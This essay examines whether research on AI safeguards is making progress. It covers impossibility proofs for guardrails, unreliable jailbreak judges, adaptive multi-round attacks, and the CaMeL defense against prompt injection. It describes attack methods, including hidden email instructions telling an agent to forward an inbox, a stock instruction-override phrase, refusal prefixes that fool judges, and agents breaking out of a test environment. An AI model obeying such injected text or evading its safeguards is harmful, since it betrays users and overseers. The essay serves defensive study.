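One successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable, but researchers can't prove that it is secure by accumulating failed attacks. In their 2017 blog post *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot gave this as one reason adversarial examples are hard to stop. A model normally has to work on only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, but a defended model has to give good outputs for all of them. They compared most existing defenses to whack-a-mole, because each closed some vulnerabilities and left others open.

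*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and to an OpenAI project that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. It argues that the same kind of system can succeed at mathematics and fail at safety because a proof needs one finite witness, while a safety guarantee must hold in every case.

A defense also becomes much less likely to survive as attacks accumulate. Suppose it has a 95% chance of withstanding any one serious attack, and the attacks are independent. It then has a 36% chance of withstanding 20 of them and an 8% chance of withstanding 50. A long list of broken defenses could therefore come from a field whose defenses are individually quite good.

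Lakatos didn't simply count wins and losses, so this objection, though sound against anyone who does, doesn't apply to his test. Scientific laws are universal claims too, and a single observation can contradict one. By Lakatos's standard, a programme such as Prout's can progress even if every version of it is refuted.

The asymmetry also fails to explain how defenses have lost. If defenders lost only because they have to cover every input, attackers should often have needed a new idea to find the gap. Yet Tramèr and colleagues needed none, and Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new ideas in their search attack's output.

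Goodfellow and Papernot didn't think the attacker must always win. A city can't withstand a nuclear bomb, but the defender seemed to them to have the advantage in cryptography, given reasonable assumptions. They also cited differential privacy, a way of adding randomness to a calculation so that its result doesn't expose any individual's data. Its guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, and it covers attacks nobody has invented yet. They left open whether defending against adversarial examples is hopeless. Two years later, randomized smoothing provided a guarantee of this kind for small changes to images, so a universal claim about a classifier can be proved if it is narrow enough.

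### Vassilev's proof

Some researchers have tried to prove that no defense can be complete. The best-known attempt is *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST and the first author of its taxonomy of attacks. The paper adapts a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules that includes arithmetic and that a machine can check leaves some true statements unproved. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's article in May 2026, and NIST announced it in June as a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

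Vassilev starts with a policy that classifies prompts as acceptable or unacceptable. Prompts can be any length, and infinitely many are unacceptable, because adding a harmless preface to an unacceptable prompt produces a longer unacceptable one. Vassilev models the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify.

The proof uses a version of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the length of computer programs. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a string with no pattern needs a program about as long as itself. Choose a number n and consider statements of this form, where x is an unacceptable prompt:

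No program of n bits or fewer prints x.

There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs that short, and each prints at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.

Suppose the checker could verify a proof of one such statement. A programmer could write a search program that goes through every unacceptable prompt and every possible proof in order, stops at the first proof the checker accepts, and prints the prompt that proof is about. The search program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program is about 10,020 bits long. But it would print a prompt that was just proved to be unprintable by any program of a million bits or fewer. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify any of these statements, although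 infinitely many are true.

Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that doesn't follow. The proof shows that the checker can't verify certain facts about how long a program must be to print a prompt. A guardrail doesn't need those facts to decide whether to block the prompt.

Suppose a policy blocks every prompt containing the word "dynamite". There are infinitely many such prompts, so Vassilev's theorem applies, and some true statements about program length have no proof. Yet one line of code can enforce the policy without a mistake. The proof also doesn't cover prompts that get through, because Vassilev's set of unacceptable prompts contains those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks".

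Blocking one word is a poor defense because people can ask about explosives without using it. But it fails because the rule doesn't match what its author wanted to block. Vassilev discusses this separately, and more convincingly, as a problem of ambiguity. A historian, a cryptography student and a thief could all ask, in the same words, how people break the encryption that banks use. This ambiguity is a good reason to expect filters to keep making mistakes, but it is a property of language, not a consequence of Gödel's theorem.

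Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. In one of its two cases, short programs can print every unacceptable prompt, so the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts the checker's refusal to accept this false statement as satisfying the theorem, although a checker should refuse false statements. In the other case, the earlier argument applies and has the same gap at the end.

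Vassilev is right that nobody can test every prompt a real system accepts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. But being unable to test every input doesn't mean that some input must get through. Randomized smoothing, for example, uses a proof to cover more images than anyone could test.

### Policies that no filter can enforce

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a theorem about what a filter lets through. They assume a model that can produce every finite string of text, and a policy that classifies each string as forbidden or permitted. A perfect filter blocks every forbidden string and passes every permitted one. The theorem is that such a filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a string is forbidden.

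One direction is immediate, because an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the filter. For the other direction, suppose a perfect filter exists and you want to know whether a string is forbidden. You run the model on one prompt after another until it produces the string, which it eventually must, and check whether the filter blocks it. Together, the model and the filter form an algorithm that decides the policy.

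Some policies that people might want aren't decidable. One example is a rule against writing any program that deletes a certain file. Given any program P that doesn't touch the file, you can write a new program that runs P and then deletes the file. The new program deletes the file only if P finishes. A filter that always judged such programs correctly could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

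Amer and colleagues also show that every filter for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, a programmer could list them as exceptions and make the filter perfect, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. No finite list of patches can therefore complete such a filter, which comes close to a formal proof that patching jailbreaks one at a time never ends.

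Others had proved related results. Amer and colleagues cite Fred Cohen's 1987 proof that no algorithm can decide whether a program is a virus, and a 2021 proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no algorithm can decide whether a machine will harm people. In 2024 Glukhov and colleagues applied this reasoning to censoring language models. They also described attackers who combine several permitted answers, which is how readers get past the output filter in the detective-novel example. Ball and colleagues took a different approach in 2026 and showed, under assumptions from cryptography, that even when a perfect filter exists, there may be no efficient one.

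Amer and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rule out a perfect filter when a model's answers have a maximum length. There are then only finitely many answers, so such a filter exists in principle, although it might be too large or slow to build. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI agents that submit their plans to a gatekeeper. A time limit makes every rule decidable, but for some plans a gatekeeper that is never wrong needs nearly the full time limit. The gatekeeper can avoid classifying every plan by working from a checkable set that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse.

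The theorem also sets no minimum for how often a filter errs in ordinary use. For any pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything permitted. But a low average error may not help much against an attacker who looks for the exceptions. Amer and colleagues give a lower limit for the expected loss each time someone uses the system:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

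Here α is the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ is the attacker's chance of getting a forbidden answer, and λ is the minimum damage from such an answer. If one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker, the attacker succeeds 10% of the time, and each success does at least $1 million of damage, then the expected loss is at least $1 per use, no matter how rarely the filter errs for everyone else. The theorem does not specify σ or the cost of an attack.

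The result affects the rival programmes differently. No filter that reads programs beforehand can always tell which of them will delete the file. A monitor that sees every action of a running program and can stop it only has to block the deletion itself. Amer and colleagues prove that it can do this perfectly. This supports the hard core of system design, but it doesn't help with most jailbreaks, where the monitor would have to judge the text before delivering it.

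### Rewriting prompts

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers defenses that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. It gives a computer-checked proof that no such defense can do three things at once: give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every prompt safe.

To see why, imagine all prompts on a line, with danger scores running smoothly from 0 to 1, and call a prompt safe if it scores below 0.5. The defense must leave prompts scoring 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because similar prompts get similar rewrites, it must also leave the prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt is not safe.

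The failure in this example is tiny, since a defense that moved every dangerous prompt to exactly 0.5 would satisfy the first two conditions and no prompt would score above the limit. Bhatt and colleagues also prove that some prompts stay clearly unsafe, but only if the danger score rises steeply enough compared with how far the defense can lower it. They say the theorem doesn't cover safety training, output filters, blocklists or classifiers that reject prompts outright. Those are most of the defenses that researchers have tested.

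### When repairs never end

If no finite list of patches can make a filter complete, continuing to patch may be rational. This is Vassilev's practical advice, and it doesn't depend on the disputed step in the proof. In NIST's announcement, the advice is to employ teams to find new attacks before real attackers do, keep updating the guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works. The aim of the advice is to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

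None of these theorems settles whether patching can achieve this, because that depends on how much each patch raises the cost of the next attack. Suppose a new jailbreak costs $1,000 to find and each patch costs $5,000. If every patch stops only the attack that prompted it, and the next attack still costs $1,000, the defender will have spent $500,000 after 100 rounds and gained only protection from those 100 attacks. If each patch instead makes the next attack 5% more expensive to find, an attack will cost about $131,500 after 100 rounds.

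Both defenders make endless repairs, and both may be acting rationally. But the second defender's patches also hinder attacks that the designers haven't seen, which is close to what Lakatos asked of a repair. Narrow patches could also make attacks more expensive if attackers eventually ran out of easy ones, but Vassilev considers the number of ways to hide a harmful request effectively limitless. The plan to outspend attackers therefore seems to need repairs that generalize, which is what Lakatos's test checks for.

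Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, argue that patching can't keep a defender ahead while new attacks take far fewer resources than new defenses. One stock phrase telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions kept working on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. They compare the problem to that of programming languages such as C, which let a faulty program overwrite memory it shouldn't touch. After decades of repairs, such errors still account for about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities. The lasting remedies are to prove the code correct, at great expense, or to use a language such as Rust that largely prevents these errors.

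They also give figures that show how far software can improve without being perfect. Professional software has about 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines. NASA spends about $30 million a year on one program of 400,000 lines and gets the rate down to 0.01 per thousand, or about 4 errors in total instead of 6,000 to 20,000. NASA's engineers achieved an error rate more than a thousand times lower than usual even though no algorithm can find every error in every program. So even if an impossibility theorem explains why defenders never finish, they can still be faulted if the thousandth repair works no better than the first.

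### Objections to the test itself

Other objections apply to Lakatos's test in any field. *Adding Methodological Testing to Naur's Anti-formalism* (2012) quotes Feyerabend's summary of Lakatos's standards, which judge a programme over a period of time and in comparison with its rivals. Feyerabend complained that Lakatos never said how long the period should be. A degenerating programme may later recover, so without a time limit the test never obliges anyone to abandon it.

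Later writers have largely accepted this. *String Theory and General Methodology* (2009) observes that Lakatos's rules can justify either abandoning or keeping a programme, and suggests that they may be more useful to historians than to working scientists. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) agrees that the state of a programme becomes really clear only in hindsight, but notes that Lakatos had earlier wanted people to use his categories in current debates.

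The history of adversarial training shows how easily an early verdict can be wrong. In their 2017 post, Goodfellow and Papernot used adversarial training and defensive distillation as examples of defenses that accidentally hide gradients. On that evidence, someone could reasonably have called adversarial training a degenerating programme, but Mądry and colleagues published a much more durable version the same year. Defensive distillation saw no comparable improvement, and in early 2017 it would have been hard to predict which of the two methods would lead to a durable defense.

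Feyerabend's objection is therefore a good reason not to tell researchers to stop work on filters or robust training, but a weaker reason to withhold judgment about the results so far. A company that has to choose a defense this year can't wait to see whether a programme recovers, and it can set its own deadline even though Lakatos didn't set one.

Kuhn argued that there is no neutral way to compare rival programmes, because each side judges by its own standards. Defense research has some of this problem. People who train models measure how often a model resists an attack, while people who design systems assume that it will sometimes fail and measure how much damage follows. A system that restricts what a compromised agent can do achieves nothing by the first measure, because the model is as easy to fool as before. Halving the success rate of attacks may be worth little by the second measure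 if a persistent attacker still gets in. The two sides could still agree that an email agent has failed if it sends a private file to a stranger, and they can count how often that happens under either kind of defense. Kuhn's objection is harder to answer for jailbreaks, because people disagree about which answers are harmful.

Laudan proposed a different measure in his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*. He thought science advances by solving problems, either puzzling observations or confusions within a theory, and that a good theory solves many while creating few new ones. This measure seems to suit security better, because a repair that solves a problem can count as progress even if it leads to no new predictions. For example, Cunningham and colleagues' large saving in computing would count directly, because the computing the filters required was a real obstacle to using them.

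It is hard to decide what counts as one problem. In the detective-novel example, Laudan's count would have scored the phrase list and the output filter equally until testers tried requests that neither repair's designers had used. If the count includes problems nobody has met yet, somebody has to predict which of them a repair will solve and then test the prediction, much as Lakatos required. If it includes only known problems, designers can improve their score by translating the phrase list into one more language.

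## First point of dispute: whether published results can show progress

People who think defense research is degenerating can cite the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, while those who think it is progressing can cite the 40-fold rise AISI reported in the effort needed to break a model. Both arguments assume that the published numbers measure what they seem to measure, and that published papers are a fair sample of the defenses people have built. There are good reasons to doubt both assumptions.

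### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of research on attacks and defenses may produce no meaningful progress, and that progress is becoming harder to track. They compare language models with image classifiers, where progress was slow even though researchers had a correct label, a limit on the attacker and a loss to maximize. Two of the four researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, have broken many defenses.

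Jailbreak research has no formal definition of "harmful" and no limit on allowed inputs. Under a loose definition, asking a model to repeat a harmful text would count as a jailbreak, although the output reveals nothing new. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether an attack worked and whether it was an attack at all.

The problem is also harder to solve, because gradients are a poor guide for finding attacks in text. Rando and colleagues point out that the best attacks therefore come from people, so defenders cannot automatically generate strong attacks to train against. This part of their argument is dated, since the search attack of Nasr and colleagues later did about as well as a skilled person.

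Evaluation is hard because automated judges are unreliable and companies patch their chatbots without announcing it. If an attack works on a commercial chatbot in March and fails in June, outsiders can't go back to the March version to find out why.

Rando and colleagues answer four alternative views. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, so slower progress is no cause for alarm. They accept that work on real systems is valuable, but doubt that researchers who can't solve a small, well-defined problem will solve a large, vague one. Another is that jailbreaks are the easier problem, because an image classifier has to recognise guacamole and never apply that label to a cat, while a chatbot only has to avoid explaining how to build explosives, whatever the context. They reply that a chatbot can convey the same knowledge in many ways, including through answers to a series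 of harmless questions.

Some people argue that layers of safeguards can make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that the layers protect users, but object that outsiders can't properly test complicated, secret systems. Many researchers also point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of the average attack, but say the field has "barely improved" the worst case.

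That last reply is only partly consistent with the rest of their argument. If researchers can't measure robustness, they can't easily know that it has barely improved. One successful attack proves that a system can fail, but the two sides disagree about whether the next attack will take ten minutes or a month, which a single success can't show.

### A perfect score from a shared judge

Rando and colleagues point out that a defense could use the same language model as the judge and block whatever that model flags. The judge would then rate the defense as perfectly safe.

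Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts on the chatbot that must not reveal a murderer, with no filter in place, and 300 answers give the ending away. Sixty of these name the murderer, and the other 240 describe her, for example as the victim's second wife. The testers' judge counts only answers that name her, so they report a success rate of 6% when the real rate is 30%.

A designer now installs a copy of the judge as a filter, and it blocks the 60 answers that contain the name. When the testers repeat the same attempts, the judge flags nothing, because the filter has already removed every answer the judge would flag. The table compares this judge's scores with those of a separate judge that catches 90% of both kinds of giveaway.

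| Who scores the answers | No filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The model that is also the filter | 6% | 0% |
| A separate judge | 27% | 21.6% |
| People who know the ending | 30% | 24% |

The defense gets a perfect score, but four-fifths of the leaks continue. If readers notice that the chatbot never names anyone and start asking for descriptions, the real rate can rise well above 24% while the reported rate stays at zero. Designers may also do this without meaning to, by training a filter on much the same examples as the judge. The two will then probably miss similar leaks, and the reported rate will be too low.

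### How often judges are wrong

A judge that misses most leaks may sound far-fetched, but Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found two that missed even more. Gao gave four judges 596 answers that people had already labeled. One judge was a classifier trained for HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark, and the other three were small general-purpose models with a short grading prompt. Gao's figures imply these success rates for the same 596 answers:

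| Judge | Implied success rate | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 45% | – |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 94% |

Larger models or a better prompt would probably have done better. But the small judges also had a weakness that a defense could accidentally benefit from. When Gao put one sentence of refusal in front of a harmful answer, the judges reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. They would therefore rate a model that apologised and then complied as much safer than it was. The added refusal almost never changed the HarmBench classifier's correct verdicts, but a gradient attack changed 21 of 30.

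*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels of answers to jailbreaks and plain harmful requests, and reports that the judges did little better than chance. That overstates the problem, because people labeled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Still, false alarms among flagged answers directly inflate reported success rates. An attack called Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, and each one gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. In one comparison, this attack seemed to be the strongest, but it was the weakest after correction for false alarms.

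Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of these errors. If a is the real success rate, t the share of harmful answers the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, then on average

reported rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

In their example, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. Yet one system scores 46% and the other 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of the first system's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, but flags 90% and 30% for the second. A defense that changes how a model writes could therefore change its score without changing how often it gives harmful answers.

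Judge errors don't consistently favour either side, because misses make defenses look better than they are and false alarms make them look worse. They also don't affect evidence that needs no such judge, such as a misclassified image or a file that an email agent sent to the attacker. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the failures of image defenses or to most of the prompt-injection results of Nasr and colleagues. It applies more strongly to comparisons of jailbreak rates between models, such as those by Xu and colleagues.

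### More tries and better tries

Success rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack had 392 tries at each request and the other had one. Even with a 1% chance per try, 392 independent tries would produce at least one success about 98% of the time. They also sent plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, so much of the success credited to clever attacks may have come from repeated tries, although the two studies used different judges.

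An adaptive attacker also learns from each failure. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested this in 21 scenarios, mostly prompt injections and attempts to extract private data. Three language models attacked one another in contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker saw how the defender had responded in earlier rounds, while the defender started afresh each round. Fixed checks, such as whether a drafted reply contained a forbidden code, decided most outcomes, so those outcomes didn't depend on a judge's opinion of what is harmful.

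| Defending model | Attacks that succeeded in the first round | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Researchers who stopped after one round would have called all three models almost immune. The success rates were still rising at round 15, so these figures are not upper limits either.

In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that could not won none, although both had 15 tries. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of inputs, the sequences worked again in 67% of trials on the same model but in only 12% on a different model. A fixed set of attacks that broke last year's model can therefore make this year's model look much safer than it would against an attacker who had practised on it.

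In a small test, attackers' success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defender remembered the conversation, so even an adaptive test can give very different results depending on how it is set up.

### What shared benchmarks have fixed

Results would be easier to compare if every team used the same attacks, limits and scoring. RobustBench did this for images. Its organisers set a fixed limit on how much an attack could change an image, ran a standard set of attacks themselves and flagged results that looked unreliable. They also excluded defenses that had no usable gradient, behaved randomly, or ran a search each time they classified an image. Such designs had often made standard attacks fail without making the model more robust.

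These rules are why we can have some confidence that the rise in the best CIFAR-10 scores is real. But they also leave out work such as randomized smoothing, one of the field's clearest successes, because the ranking excludes random classifiers and records attacks rather than proofs. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects instead that simple detectors can spot nearly all the images the standard attacks produce, so those attacks would rarely succeed in practice. But an attacker who knew about a detector would try to evade it, as Carlini and Wagner did with ten earlier ones.

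Language models have several shared benchmarks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe HarmBench as a common framework for comparing automated attacks and refusals, with its own trained classifiers. JailbreakBench has a fixed set of forbidden requests, standard threat models and a public collection of attacks. Teams using the same benchmark can at least compare results on the same requests with the same scoring. But the benchmarks define success differently, so their rates are hard to compare. Developers can also train a model on the public requests or tune it to score well with a public judge. And because automated search works less well on text, neither benchmark has a standard attack as dependable as RobustBench's.

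MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tried to solve the training problem by keeping its attacks and the details of its judge secret. Maple and colleagues put 264 harmful requests to eight models with downloadable parameters, first plainly and then disguised by eleven known kinds of attack. Unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%, a gap of 7.6 points, though the gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models. An earlier version of the benchmark had found a gap of 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against taking the drop from 19.8 to 7.6 as evidence that models had become more robust, because they had changed the models, requests, attacks and judge.

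Their judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers in a human-labeled set and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. By the formula above, a judge with those error rates would report at least 37.9% on average, even for a perfectly safe model. But the benchmark's overall rate under attack was 18.7%, so the judge must have had a lower false-alarm rate on the benchmark's answers than on the labeled ones, perhaps because more of them were plain refusals. The published error rates therefore can't be used to correct the results.

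Three of the five larger models even gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues can't tell whether these models recognised the attacks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or had their answers misread by the judge. Because each attack was a single message that wasn't adapted to the model, even a good score would show little about how a model handles adaptive attackers.

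### Whether the record is a fair sample

Better measurement would not help if researchers published only some of their results. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that the field rewards attacks more than defenses. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy and, after removing duplicates, counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers. The ratio of attack to defense papers was 2.10 to 1 at security conferences and journals, but only 1.12 to 1 at AI ones.

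Zhang suggests several causes. An attack paper needs to show only one new failure, while reviewers expect a defense to work on many models, resist attackers who adapt and leave the model useful. A later attack can refute a defense paper's main claim, but an attack can remain interesting after the system it broke is no longer used. Practical defenses often need engineering that university researchers can't easily do, and companies that do it may keep the results private.

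One objection is that attacks should come first, because nobody can defend a system without knowing how it fails. Zhang accepts this for new subjects, but observes that the gap opened around 2016 and grew as the field matured. Another objection is that organisations lack defenses they can use, rather than papers about defenses. Zhang partly agrees, and asks for more support for deployment as well as public research.

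The overall ratio depends heavily on which surveys Zhang chose. Counting duplicates, the 16 surveys cite 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, or 1.4 to 1. Removing one survey of attacks on image classifiers and similar models, which cites 172 attacks and 5 defenses, would lower the ratio to 1.1 to 1. Removing one survey of certified defenses instead would raise it to 1.9 to 1. Only one of the 16 surveys is about jailbreaks. It covers guardrails and cites 35 attacks and 58 defenses. Four other surveys of language models in Zhang's wider sample cite between 0.8 and 5.1 attacks per defense. The counts also include only papers that survey writers found worth mentioning.

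Even an accurate count wouldn't show that the record is biased against defenses, since a single attack paper can break twelve of them. Selective reporting would be a more serious problem. Suppose researchers attack 100 defenses and break 60. If they publish every successful attack but only one in ten of the failed ones, readers will see 60 broken defenses and 4 that held. The share of defenses broken will appear to be 94% when it is really 60%.

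The 2018 and 2020 re-evaluations of image defenses reported every result, so selective publication by attackers can't explain the failures they found. It could still hide good defenses that nobody chose to re-evaluate, or that attackers tried to break and gave up on.

The evidence for progress also has gaps. Much of it comes from companies that decide what to publish about their safeguards and who can test them before release. Designers have little reason to report defenses that fail in private testing, so academic papers probably overstate how well a typical new defense works.

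### Tests that could settle it

Medical researchers often register what a trial will measure before they see its results, so that they can't choose a flattering outcome afterwards. Defense designers could do the same by publishing a dated forecast of which kinds of attack will succeed, how often and with how much effort. Outsiders who know the field's record but not the new design could make forecasts too, to test whether the designers' forecast is novel in Lakatos's sense. If the designers do no better than the outsiders, their explanation of the defense has added little.

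One of Jain and colleagues' experiments could have tested such a forecast. They added a paragraph to the prompt telling models to trust the original task over later text that contradicts it. In one scenario, attackers tried to get a paper accepted with forged reviewer scores, and their successes fell from 13 in 45 to none. In another, attackers tried to extract a password and succeeded 18 times in 45 both before and after the change. A designer who understood the repair could have predicted that it would help against forged authority but do little to protect secrets. If the designer had registered that prediction, the result would have been better evidence of understanding than the overall fall in attack success from 41% to 26%.

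Some of the attacks should stay secret until the defense is finished. Outsiders could then be sure that the designers hadn't used them, as Zahar and Worrall require. MLCommons has shown that an independent body can keep such a collection. But once testers run the attacks on a company's servers, the company may record and train against them, so the collection needs regular replacement. Testers would still need adaptive attacks.

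To find out whether repairs accumulate, testers would have to attack successive versions of a defense with equal budgets. AISI's two times can't settle this, since only the first model had a public attack ready to use. In a better test, testers would keep a frozen copy of each version, which would also solve the problem of silent patches. Each version would then go to a different team of similar skill, and all the teams would attack in the same month with the same number of hours, queries and dollars. Using a different team for each version would prevent teams from reusing what they had learned from another version.

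If teams take an average of 10 hours to find a universal jailbreak for the first version of a filter, 11 for the second and 9 for the third, each repair has probably stopped only the attack that prompted it. If they take 10, 40 and 150 hours, the repairs have made new attacks harder to find, and neither better attackers nor a lucky public jailbreak can explain the increase. For the longer times to show progress, the versions would also have to refuse about the same share of harmless requests. People would need to label a sample of the answers from each version, because an automated judge's errors can change from one version to the next.

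A rise in hours alone wouldn't prove better understanding, so the equal-budget test works best with registered forecasts. The main obstacle is access. Academic designers can publish their code, but a company would have to give outsiders working copies of its old safeguards and let them publish the results, even if they are unfavorable.

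## Second point of dispute: whether changing the problem counts as progress

Many researchers no longer try to build a model that nobody can fool. Some limit what a fooled model can do, some keep dangerous knowledge out of it, and some try to repair it faster. Others argue that most companies can do without a robust model. Each of these is a problem-shift, meaning that it replaces one problem with another. Lakatos would ask whether the new problem matters more than the old one or is only easier.

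Researchers may have little reason to stick with the old problem. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued that research on tiny pixel changes had little to do with real attackers, who rarely have to keep their changes invisible. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Carlini and colleagues defended the pixel problem as an easy test that any secure model ought to pass, but that argument is weaker when the system no longer relies on the model being secure.

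### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, protects an agent against prompt injection without making its model any harder to fool. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, works through a harmless request: find Bob's address in my last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. A planning model reads only this request and turns it into a short program with three steps:

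1. Fetch the last email.
2. Ask a second model to find Bob's address in it.
3. Send the reminder to that address.

The second model reads the email but has no tools, and its answer must be in the form of an email address. Suppose the email contains an attacker's hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox. The planning model never receives that instruction, and no step in the program forwards anything, so the attack fails even if both models would follow the instruction.

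A subtler attacker could hide text claiming that Bob has a new address. The plan would stay the same, but the reminder would go to the attacker. Willison's earlier design, which also separated the two models, had this weakness. CaMeL deals with it by tagging every value with its source. Because the address came from an email, the software running the program treats it as untrusted, and a policy can require the user's approval before anything goes to an unfamiliar address. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection that reaches the second model can only alter a value, and the policies check values before a tool uses them.

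CaMeL does much less against jailbreaks. Tallam and Miller point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) that it treats the user's message as benign. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so the planning model would receive the attack as a trusted request. The harm is also usually in the answer, not in an action that a policy could block.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on system designers' prediction that a more easily fooled model should do little extra harm. The researchers built teams in which one agent assigns work to others, and tried 949 combinations of task and injection on each of five models. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. The last column is for a version of CaMeL that the researchers extended for teams.

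| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Extended CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The attack success rate depended heavily on the model without CaMeL but hardly at all with it, as the prediction requires. However, the attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without a defense, so this was not a hard test.

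The handful of attacks that beat CaMeL on individual agents exposed a hidden lemma. Each agent treats the agent above it as its user. When the lead agent copied text from a website into its instructions to a messaging agent, the messaging agent received the untrusted text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that almost any team of this kind has the flaw if one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their extension sends instructions and data through separate channels, and stops a program from putting any tool output into the instructions. It stopped all the remaining attacks, which had all exploited this flaw.

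This repair does well on the checklist. The researchers explained the failure and derived a fix from the explanation. They also expected ordinary CaMeL to keep stopping attacks that have to take over one particular agent's plan, and it did, though they ran only five trials. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, had helped design CaMeL, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. *INFUSE* (2026) is less encouraging. It reports that a simplified CaMeL-style control, which checked the commands an agent gave to a computer, barely changed the attack success rate, though its researchers warn against extending this result to every version of CaMeL.

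### What the restrictions cost

A critic can call all this a retreat, because a restricted agent does less. According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the benchmark's banking tasks. With the policies on, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed ordinary tasks in only 18 of 48 attempts, about half as many as with the policies off.

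With the policies off, some attacks succeeded. In one task, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file asked for, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose which tools the agent used.

The policies reduce the number of tasks an agent can complete because people often want it to act on something it has read, such as a bill. Garby and colleagues built a system that lets the planning model approve particular uses of untrusted data in advance, before it could have seen any injection. The system completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. Tracking can establish where a bill came from but not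 whether the user owes the money. Garby and colleagues note that four separately built systems, including CaMeL, left much the same few cases unsolved.

They also found ways secrets could leak past CaMeL's tags. Their own system has a computer-checked proof that data cannot get past the tags in this way, except where a program explicitly approves it. The proof covers any program the planning model might write, so it is much broader than a certificate for small pixel changes.

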